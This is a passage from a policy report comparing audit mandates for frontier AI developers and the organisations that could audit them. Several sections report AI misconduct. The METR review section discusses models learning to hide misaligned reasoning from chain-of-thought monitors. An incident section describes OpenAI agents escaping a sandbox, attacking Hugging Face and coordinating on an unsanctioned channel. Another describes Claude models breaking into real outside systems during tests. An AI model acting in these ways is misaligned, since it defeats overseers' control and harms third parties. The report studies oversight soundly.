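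NetChoice's objection is therefore only partly right. Auditing standards govern how an auditor works, while the Act and the safety plan set the criteria for judging the developer. Existing standards can require an auditor to gather sufficient evidence, but they cannot establish how much is sufficient to support a claim that a classifier stops nearly all attempts to get help with a weapon. Ten thousand automated attacks might be plenty or far too few, depending on how inventive the attackers are, and no profession has settled how much testing is enough.

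By 2028 an organization may have published a standard that most auditors use, and "generally accepted" could then refer to that standard. Until one exists, each auditor will have to choose a method and defend it. Illinois officials may also suggest changes to the Act in the annual reports they must produce from January 2029.

### Mandates that legislators proposed and then dropped

Before Illinois acted, legislators in California and New York had also tried to create an audit duty.

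California first tried to require audits in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to retain a third-party auditor to assess their compliance with it. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to set auditing standards, a task that Illinois later assigned to no one. In the passages of the veto message that the committee reproduces, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on enough evidence. He did not object to audits in those passages.

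Its successor, SB 53, had no audit clause until July 2025, when the committee proposed one and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed. The committee compared a developer that assesses itself to a student grading his own exam. It acknowledged that the market for AI auditors was immature, as several people had said in public comments on the draft California report, so it delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the market time to develop. It argued that governments should encourage markets that serve the public good when economic forces do not support them.

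The clause was more precise than the Illinois Act in some respects. The auditor would have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in the safety of these models. The audit report would have had to identify any substantial breaches and every part of the plan too unclear for anyone to tell whether the developer had followed it. The auditor could also have been fined up to $10,000 for violations, whereas the civil penalties for audit failures in Illinois fall on the developer. But the clause was weaker on independence, because it required an "independent third-party auditor" without banning financial interests or contingent fees.

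The clause lasted less than two months. A California Legislature analysis lists its removal among later amendments, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported in early September that legislators had removed it the week before. In the same round of amendments, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The final law also reduced fines for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

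No official reason for dropping the audits is apparent. At the committee's 11 September hearing on the amended bill, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener went through the main changes without mentioning audits, and no committee member asked about them. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders to address "good faith concerns". The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. Transformer describes industry lobbying that summer, mostly in private, about needless paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. An audit requirement could raise all of these worries, but that does not show that they caused its removal.

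As introduced, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to retain auditors to verify their compliance and to submit annual reports to the attorney general. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that legislators removed the requirement after concerns about its cost and effectiveness, before both chambers passed the bill in June 2025. It does not identify who raised those concerns.

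Sources disagree about when New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement. The California committee wrote in July 2025 that the bill still contained audits when it passed, and the NYU Stern Center also places their removal after passage, during negotiations with the governor. MultiState's account, that legislators removed the audits before passing the bill, is more convincing because it appeared in the week of the vote and compares the passed bill with the original. The committee may have been reading an older version, since it also credited the bill with whistleblower protections that, according to MultiState, legislators had deleted along with the audits. MultiState's later article *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* predicted that safety advocates would try to add an audit requirement to both states' laws.

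### New York's second attempt

A New York bill would amend the RAISE Act to require each large developer to engage a "third party verifier" every year. Senator Gounardes introduced the bill, S10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), on 15 May 2026. A version with the same text, A11636 (New York State Assembly, 2026), went to an Assembly committee on 29 July.

The bill defines a third party verifier as a person, "other than an affiliate of a large frontier developer", whom a large developer engages to verify its compliance with its own safety plan. The definition excludes only affiliates and does not require any particular skill. It also does not clearly exclude a rival developer. A rival is not an affiliate of the company it would be checking, and it is unclear whether a large frontier developer itself counts as an "affiliate of a large frontier developer".

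Under the bill, a developer could choose any verifier before 1 January 2029, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From that date, it could use only verifiers accredited by the oversight office that the RAISE Act creates. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the office as part of the state's Department of Financial Services. To be accredited, a verifier would need expertise in corporate compliance and frontier model safety, and an ability to deal with conflicts of interest. The office could revoke accreditation and bar a verifier's employees from working for frontier developers for some time after they leave the verifier.

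The bill has a drafting problem. Its ban on financial stakes expressly applies to the period before 2029, and the clause that takes over then requires only accreditation. The office could write a similar ban into its regulations, and presumably would, but the bill does not require it to. The ban on contingent fees has no end date.

The New York State Senate bill would also give the verifier a wider task than SB 53's auditor had. The verifier would report breaches of the plan, unclear passages in it, unlawful redactions, and anything the developer had told the public or the government about catastrophic risk that was inconsistent with the verifier's findings. Like the Illinois ban on false statements, this could lead the verifier to assess the substance of the developer's claims as well as its procedures. The office would have until July 2028 to set out how much access developers must give,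 and would review its rules every year. These rules would partly solve the problem of undefined standards, though that depends on the office finding staff with enough expertise to write them.

### When the European code requires outside evaluators

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Transformer reports that most frontier companies except Meta had signed it by September 2025, and that OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers who sign it as compliant with California's requirements.

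The code requires outside tests of the model but not an audit of the safety plan. Before release, when a developer assesses a model's systemic risks (large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control), independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the developer's own tests. The evaluators produce evidence about the model, and the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the developer must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions so they can keep looking for problems.

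To be "adequately qualified", evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information. The code requires evaluators to be independent, but its qualification criteria do not include a list of forbidden financial ties like the one in Illinois.

A developer may skip the outside tests before release in two situations. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been fully assessed. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the EU's AI Office why it had no outside evaluators.

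This exception addresses the complaint that auditors do not exist. Illinois has no equivalent, so a developer that cannot find a competent auditor in 2028 would be in breach. The European exception protects a developer that has searched honestly, but it also gives developers a reason to search badly, because a company that offered too little money or time might receive no suitable applications and so qualify for the exception. The AI Office would have to detect this from the company's own explanation.

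### Two voluntary promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is much less specific. The companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord names no auditors and no standards, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could claim to have kept the promise whether it asked its accountants to confirm that a committee meets four times a year or invited specialists to spend months examining its safeguards.

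Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is also voluntary, but in it Anthropic promises to work towards outside reviews of its Risk Reports. These reviews would come closer to an adequacy audit than anything in the Illinois Act. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewer, decides what counts as a disqualifying conflict and can change the policy. METR's review of November 2026 shows that an outside reviewer can disagree with the company, but METR takes no payment for this work, and the policy does not guarantee that future reviewers will be in the same position.

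Anthropic has also promised a yearly outside assessment, but in its current form it would not meet Illinois's audit requirement. An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer fully followed its plan, while Anthropic's assessor reviews procedure and leaves out "substantive outcomes". The two may also review different documents, because Anthropic keeps separate frameworks for legal compliance.

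In Illinois, however, a voluntary promise can become binding. The Act requires a large developer to describe, in its statutory safety plan, its use of third parties, and to comply with that plan. If a company copied a promise of outside risk reviews into the plan, breaking that promise could lead to a penalty. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less in the plan than in its public policy.

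### The instruments compared

The table leaves out SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, both of which would have tested compliance.

| Instrument | Who qualifies | Who appoints | Conflicts barred | Compliance or adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with frontier safety experts | Developer | Financial interest in either direction; contingent fees | Compliance, plus an assessment of internal controls |
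| SB 53 audit clause (removed in 2025) | An independent auditor with compliance and technical experts | Developer | None specified beyond "independent" | Compliance, plus the clarity of the plan |
| New York S10373/A11636 (proposed) | Any non-affiliate until 2029, then only accredited verifiers | Developer | Contingent fees; financial stakes in either direction until 2029, then as the office's rules provide | Compliance, plus clarity, redactions and public statements |
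| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise, testing experience and information security | Developer | No list of financial ties in the qualification criteria | Neither directly; evaluators test the model and the developer judges the risk |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Not specified | Company | No standard named | Not specified |
| Anthropic's policy: yearly assessment (voluntary) | A third party | Anthropic | Left to Anthropic's judgement | Compliance with procedural commitments |
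| Anthropic's policy: Risk Report review (voluntary, still experimental) | Outside reviewers | Anthropic | Left to Anthropic's judgement | Closer to adequacy |

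## Which organisations could do the work

Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't specify a profession, so in 2028 a developer could hire accountants, consultants, lawyers or a research non-profit. Auditing the weapons commitment in Anthropic's policy, for example, can require someone to trace exempt users back through the approval records, which is ordinary work for an accountant. It can also require someone to attack the classifiers, a biologist to judge whether the answers that get through would help a novice, and someone to interview managers who may not want to be candid.

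Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. That standard is probably too strict for a compliance audit, since confirming that a test took place takes less skill than designing one, but it seems about right for an adequacy audit.

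### Six kinds of reviewer compared

In 2025 Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm on five criteria:

| Kind of reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation organisations | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
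| Specialist AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm scores well on everything. The Big Four accounting firms lack only AI expertise, which is the main strength of the evaluation organisations. Homewood and colleagues suggest using a Big Four firm alone for the simplest possible review, and adding an evaluation organisation or experts in particular dangers for more ambitious ones.

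The ratings are the authors' judgements and draw on research about other industries, not on trial audits of AI developers. METR, one of the organisations rated, was also one of the authors' institutions. The paper discusses conflicts of interest elsewhere, but independence is not one of the five criteria, so a firm could score "high" on all of them and still be the wrong choice because it lacks independence.

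### Accounting firms

The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) audited every company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies in 2017. They also check companies' compliance with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, and this work resembles a safety-plan audit more closely than bookkeeping does. They know how to sample records and document evidence, and they have learned to protect secrets by working for banks and defence clients.

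The Big Four accounting firms' responsible-AI teams do not usually focus on frontier models. Homewood and colleagues add that the quality of a Big Four audit may depend on the partner in charge, and partners with experience in this field may not exist yet. The firms might not want the work, because there are few clients and their reputation could suffer if something goes wrong.

The accounting profession is keen on AI work in general. In a foreword to EY's *AI assessments*, the head of the International Federation of Accountants writes that accountants are "already equipped to evaluate systems, interpret data" and exercise sound judgment. The foreword is partly promotional, but the paper also lists the need for qualified professionals as a challenge. It divides assessments into those of governance, conformity with rules, and system performance. Accountants have a good claim to the first two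 but would need help with the third, at least where "performance" means a system's ability to assist with a weapon.

Since 2025 the Big Four have learned more about AI products. Deloitte's alliance with Anthropic, for example, includes the certification of 15,000 professionals. But knowing how to install Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a client's finance department does not teach someone to judge whether its safeguards would stop a user who wanted to poison people. The "low" rating for AI expertise therefore still looks fair, and the alliance adds a commercial tie that Deloitte would have to explain as an auditor.

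### Management consultancies and private consultants

Homewood and colleagues saw little reason to choose a consultancy such as McKinsey or Accenture, which they thought had much the same strengths as a Big Four firm but lacked its experience of compliance reviews.

Anthropic nevertheless chose a consultancy, Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator with continuing access to the company. It announced the arrangement in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as people intend (their alignment). The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. ITPro's *Anthropic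 moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also evaluate other developers' models.

Consultants are serious candidates because they make their living by entering unfamiliar organisations, interviewing people at every level, and working out how decisions are really made. An auditor in Illinois has to find out whether the executive responsible for safety can actually delay a release, and people who have spent their careers testing models may never have had to answer such a question. Consultancies also have procedures for protecting the secrets of governments and banks. Anthropic adds that Accenture understands how businesses use AI, which should help with ordinary misuse and malfunction, though probably less with biological weapons.

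Accenture may also have the capacity to do the work. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on Claude. Even if only one in a thousand of them could learn to audit a safety plan, Accenture would have thirty auditors, in a field where a team of six is considered substantial.

But the training prepares consultants to deploy the model for customers, and it is unclear how much would carry over to auditing. Faculty may have the right specialists, but then the expertise would come from one unit, and the parent company would supply mainly staff and management. Consultants also advise managers, who can ignore the advice and keep it private, while an auditor reports a conclusion for outsiders to rely on. Homewood and colleagues rate consultancies' reputation as only "medium" because large companies rely on their work but outside stakeholders do not.

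Consultants also make their money by selling advice, often to the companies they would be auditing or to those companies' customers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Whether such business should disqualify a firm is a question about independence, but the business can also affect the quality of the work, because a consultant who doubts that a model is safe would be questioning a product that colleagues are installing for clients.

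For these reasons a consultancy is easier to defend as one member of an audit team than as the firm that signs the report.

Chiodo's experience suggests that private consultants who work alone or in small firms can bring years of practice and fewer commercial ties. One consultant could find the weak steps in a safety plan's reasoning but, by Chiodo's own standard, could not audit a company with hundreds of specialised roles. Small firms could also fail the Illinois competence test for the same reason as new firms.

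### Evaluation organisations

Evaluation organisations know the most about how frontier models can go wrong. METR, which Beth Barnes formed in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research examines whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, studies how models behave under different conditions.

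Krywko describes a Transluce experiment that shows why this knowledge matters. The researchers kept the tasks the same but changed who the model was apparently dealing with. The answers tended to be more cautious when that person seemed to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but an auditor unaware of it might run a test under a developer's name and overestimate the safeguards.

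Even the specialists lack a mature science of AI evaluation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford evaluations researcher, says that results get less accurate as systems become more complex. A "high" rating for AI expertise therefore means that these organisations know more than the other candidates, not that they can reliably predict what a model will do.

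Homewood and colleagues rated them only "medium" for handling sensitive information, and two security incidents that METR disclosed later, in 2026, support some caution. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR published an account of both incidents and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds several developers' unredacted documents is an attractive target. From 2029, a California law on registering auditors will require them to keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A small non-profit may find that harder than an accounting firm.

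### METR's review of a risk report

Evaluation organisations also have the most informative public record. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the passages it planned to redact. The work took about ten weeks, from 20 August to late October.

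For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read Anthropic's unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not passed a danger threshold. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Others concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

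The chain of thought matters because Anthropic monitors it for signs of misbehaviour. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing down bad reasoning, the model may stop writing it down without behaving any better. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

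A reviewer without METR's background would probably have accepted the first answer or never asked the question. This is the best evidence so far that AI expertise changes what an outside review finds. METR's comments also changed other parts of the report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new.

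METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It disagreed with part of Anthropic's reasoning, because it thought a model could learn misaligned behaviour that leaves little trace in the chain of thought.

The review also had limits, most of which METR stated. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of how far the company had scaled up training, accounting for better algorithms. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It could not publish the checklist answers. Anthropic read the review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement but made no changes. METR relied on Anthropic's word that nobody had reported breaches of its policy related to sabotage.

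An accountant would have been uneasy relying on a single interview. METR was also assessing an argument about risk, so its review is weak evidence that it could carry out a compliance audit, which requires checking a year of records against a list of promises. The "low" rating for compliance reviews may deserve to rise, but only slightly.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next prominent case was an investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents. In July 2026, the agents escaped from an isolated test environment and mounted a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned and exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

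METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI had agreed to this, and they had no legal power to demand anything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack. Redwood Research's online copy gives the period covered as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

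According to The Decoder, METR had said a month earlier that a thorough investigation of this kind would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments in which to reconstruct the incident, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. METR also said narrower investigations could establish basic facts more quickly, and six days on site fits that description better.

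An investigation after an incident needs speed and technical skill, and a law firm or an accounting firm would probably have needed specialist help to make sense of so many messages between AI agents in that time. But the investigators asked how the agents behaved and reasoned. Determining whether OpenAI had followed its own safety plan takes different evidence, such as who approved the test and what the plan required of them.

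### Security firms and the tests with Irregular

Security audit firms such as NCC Group and IOActive break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. They can check whether a thief could steal a model's weights, and they are used to holding information that would be dangerous if leaked. Most know little about AI models or about how a company governs risk. Mandiant, another well-known firm, belongs to Google, so it would not be a third party at Google DeepMind, and other developers might not want a rival's subsidiary reading their files.

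Some newer contractors specialise in the security of AI systems. One of them, Irregular, worked with Anthropic to test how well Claude models can hack. Such tests should run in a sealed environment that imitates real targets, but Tom's Guide reports that in several cases the models reached the open internet and got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three organisations were affected and that the evaluations had been misconfigured.

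Keeping a test network apart from the internet is basic security engineering, a skill developers hire specialists for. Whichever company made the mistake, involving a specialist did not prevent it. A firm's field is therefore weak evidence of its competence, and a developer choosing an auditor should ask how the firm checks its own work.

Misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a real system, but not why the model went on to break in. Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An auditor with only a security background might end the investigation once the network was fixed. METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents in the autumn of 2026.

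Testing contractors also have a different role from auditors. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "supplementation" for outsiders adding expertise or capacity to a developer's own assessments. A contractor that had helped to build a developer's tests would be reviewing its own work if it later audited them.

### Specialist AI audit firms and law firms

Firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI already audit AI systems. They check, for example, whether hiring software meets New York City's rules on bias, or whether a company manages AI as the international standard ISO 42001 prescribes. Homewood and colleagues say some of these firms are good at turning abstract policies into concrete procedures, which is useful when a safety plan is vague. Their usual clients are businesses that use AI models and have modest security needs, so the firms have had little reason to build the defences needed to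 protect a frontier developer's secrets. They are middling on four criteria and weak on the last, so they could plausibly carry out a compliance review on the developer's premises, where no files leave the building.

Large law firms such as Latham & Watkins have experience with internal investigations, and some have served as outside monitors of companies' compliance. They are good at getting information from people who are reluctant to give it, a skill that may be more valuable than the 2025 ratings imply. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two former OpenAI employees say they believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one says colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account and says it dismissed them for violating its rules on sensitive information. Either way, staff who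 have heard such a story will want to know exactly what they may tell an auditor, and a lawyer can negotiate that in advance.

Homewood and colleagues also count attorney-client privilege, which can keep communications with a lawyer out of court, as an advantage of law firms. Privilege benefits the developer, but its value to everyone else is mixed, because an audit exists to give outsiders a conclusion and the grounds for it, and privilege can keep those grounds confidential. Law firms also rarely know much about frontier models or computer security, so they would need technical specialists for most of the work.

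### Universities and other non-profits

The 2025 comparison does not include universities. They employ biologists, chemists, statisticians and security researchers whom no audit firm could afford to keep on staff all year, and academics already take part in this work through other bodies. For example, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, leads Transluce. Universities themselves seem less suited to signing an audit, because researchers expect to choose their questions and publish their findings, while an auditor has to cover a fixed list of questions by a deadline and keep many of the findings secret. An ordinary department is also a poor place to store the details of a developer's security. Universities are likely to contribute more by lending experts to an audit team.

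Some non-profits could help without auditing anyone. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, has a director of standards, and common standards would help the other candidates show their competence.

### Joint audits

No single kind of organisation has every skill, so the obvious solution is to combine several. Homewood and colleagues write that a developer can contract separately with each firm, hire a consortium under one contract, or hire a lead auditor that subcontracts the specialist work. Brundage and colleagues favour subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the range of skills needed. Accounting firms often bring in outside experts for specialised audits, and occasionally lend staff to others.

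Joint audits cost more to set up, and they can make it unclear which auditor is responsible for what. Suppose accountants confirm that a developer tested its weapons classifiers every quarter, and an evaluation organisation confirms that the test was a good one. Both findings are correct, but the developer tested an older version of the classifiers than the one its customers use, and each auditor assumed the other had checked the version. The developer can then publish two favourable findings even though the classifiers in use have never been properly tested.

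Separate contracts carry the greatest risk of leaving gaps in coverage. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The division of labour is sensible for a set of research projects, but an audit would also need somebody to look for anything the four assignments don't cover.

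A lead auditor is one organisation that signs the conclusion and is responsible for all of it, including the parts that others did. The investigation at OpenAI worked a little like this, since Greenblatt took part as a contractor to METR. But a lead auditor has to know enough to challenge its specialists. An accounting firm that just attaches an evaluator's report to its own takes responsibility for work it cannot judge. Illinois requires the audit report to list everyone involved, but doing so does not settle who is to blame for a gap.

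Which organisation leads should probably depend on the kind of audit. An accounting firm could lead a compliance audit, where most of the evidence is records, and hire an evaluation organisation for the technical parts. In an adequacy audit, the central judgement is about the models and their safeguards, so it would make more sense for the evaluation organisation to lead and the accounting firm to assist.

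### How many auditors there are

All these arrangements draw on the same few people. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can conduct rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Money is no longer the main obstacle for METR, the best-known of them. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive, Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

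Estimates of the wider pool of potential auditors are rough. Tom's Guide repeats a documentary's claim that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 who work on artificial general intelligence. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter on standards for independent evaluators, so the documentary's figure for safety looks too low, though many of the signatories may not want to become auditors.

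The number of developers that will need an audit by 2028 is also uncertain, but six to twelve seems a reasonable guess. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and twelve had published safety plans by May 2025, though some of those twelve may not meet the Illinois thresholds.

The teams that evaluators have placed inside developers are a better guide to the work involved than total staff numbers. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work, to assess four claims about one kind of danger. One such assessment a year at each of twelve developers would take 24 person-years. If weapons and cyberattacks each needed as much work, the total would be 72 person-years, not counting any review of internal controls. A compliance audit might need far less, since it would not repeat all the research.

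Seventy-two people would be a tiny fraction of the staff at a Big Four firm or Accenture. To supply that many, the handful of small evaluation organisations, which already have trouble hiring, would have to expand rapidly while competing with developers for the same people. The work would also come all at once, because most of these developers would have to hire their first Illinois auditor at the start of 2028. Accountants and consultants can provide most of the staff by then, but each team will still need a few people who know enough about AI to think of asking Anthropic about its training.

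## What counts as independence, tested on hard cases

Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the people who know enough to audit a frontier developer own shares in one. Others used to work for one or hope to in the future. An audit needs their knowledge, but its readers also need to believe that the auditor had no reason to be lenient with the company. Independence rules exist to give readers grounds for that belief.

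Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor has independence of mind if nothing outside the evidence distorts their judgement. They have independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew their circumstances would not conclude that something had distorted it. One can exist without the other. An auditor who owns a million dollars of the developer's shares may still judge the developer fairly, while an auditor with no ties at all may come to like the safety team too much to keep asking it awkward questions.

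The law mostly regulates the appearance of independence, because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind. An official can check a share register before the audit starts, but a biased conclusion often looks the same as an honest mistake. Auditors may not recognize their own bias either. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2006 article by Don Moore, Philip Tetlock and others on "moral seduction", the gradual and largely unconscious process by which honest professionals come to see things as their clients do. Appearance also matters because an audit is useful only if outsiders rely on it, and they can judge the auditor's independence only by what they can see.

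Rules about auditors' circumstances therefore exclude some people who would have been fair and admit others whose bias comes from sources no rule could list.

### Shares, fees and revenue

Under US securities rules, an accounting firm cannot audit a company if the firm, anyone on the audit team, or their spouse or dependants directly own even one of its shares. An indirect investment disqualifies the firm only if it is material. The rule is strict because a small change in a company's value can matter a great deal to an auditor. For example, a lead auditor who holds $4 million of a developer's shares would lose $200,000 if an honest, critical report cut their value by 5 percent.

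An auditor who owns shares in a listed developer can sell them. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier developers are still private, which makes it hard for former employees to sell their shares at short notice. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what it holds, would not help. If the auditor knows that the trustee cannot sell the shares, the auditor knows that the trust still holds them. Other developers are included in stock indices, so an auditor with an ordinary index fund may own a small stake in one without having chosen to.

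The ban on contingent fees has the widest support of any independence rule. It appears in US accounting rules, European law, the Illinois Act and the standard that AI evaluators wrote for themselves, and it disqualifies no competent auditor. But it covers only the fee for the present audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor might still think future work depends on favourable findings. An auditor who earns $2 million a year and hopes to stay for five years could lose $8 million in later fees if the first report displeases the developer, even though no contract ties those fees to the result.

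Accountants also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues give the usual benchmarks as 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. The international code of ethics for accountants uses 15 percent for clients of public importance, such as listed companies. A firm that exceeds this threshold two years running must consider having an outside accountant review its work, and after five years it must normally give up the audit. Under Britain's standard, a firm must give up a listed client that regularly supplies more than 10 percent of its fees.

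Suppose an auditor's only clients are five frontier developers that pay equal fees. Each supplies 20 percent of its revenue, which is above both benchmarks. The auditor would need seven such clients to bring each below 15 percent, and ten to bring each down to 10 percent. If only six to twelve developers need an audit, at most one specialist firm could meet even the 15 percent benchmark, since two would need at least 14 clients between them. A rule meant to protect independence would then leave every developer with the same auditor, with no other auditor's methods for comparison.

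Brundage and colleagues suggest either raising the threshold for AI audits or using firms that also earn money elsewhere. If each of the five developers pays $2 million, the auditor needs another $3.3 million of income to meet the 15 percent benchmark, or another $10 million to meet the 10 percent one. A 25 percent threshold would admit the auditor without any other income, but losing one client would still cost it a fifth of its income. The Big Four accounting firms would easily meet any of these benchmarks because $2 million is a tiny share of their income, but the other work they do raises a separate problem for their independence.

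### Other work for the same developer

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and one of them recorded that Enron's payments might reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron, which filed for bankruptcy that December after revealing that it had overstated its profits for years in accounts that Andersen had approved.

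The fees do not prove that consulting changed Andersen's judgement, but they show what a partner who objected to Enron's accounts would have put at risk. More than half of the $52 million was for work other than the audit, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen twice what the audit earned. Yet Enron supplied well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below a firm-wide benchmark of 10 or 15 percent. Dependence on a large client better explains what happened in the Houston office, where Enron was by far the most important account. Britain's standard allows for this when a firm does not share its profits firm-wide, by comparing the client's fees with the income of the part of the firm that determines the lead partner's profits.

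Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Among other restrictions, a listed company's auditor may no longer keep the company's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or act as its management. The company's audit committee, a group of its directors, must approve most of the auditor's other work in advance, including tax advice.

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes another approach. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit of how they meet their legal duties, such as managing the risks from illegal content. Article 37(3) says the auditing organisation must be independent of the platform and free of conflicts of interest, and adds three specific conditions:

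- The auditor has not sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and promises not to sell any in the 12 months after it.
- The auditor has not audited the platform under the Act for more than 10 consecutive years.
- The fee does not depend on the result.

The organisation also needs proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics.

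Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling their clients a list of services, nearly all of them related to finance. Copying that list into an AI audit law would do little to stop a firm from being paid to attack a developer's classifiers in March and then auditing them in September. The European condition would cover that firm, because the paid testing concerns the matter under audit. It would also cut off an ordinary source of income for evaluation organisations, which would have to choose between testing a developer's models and auditing the developer.

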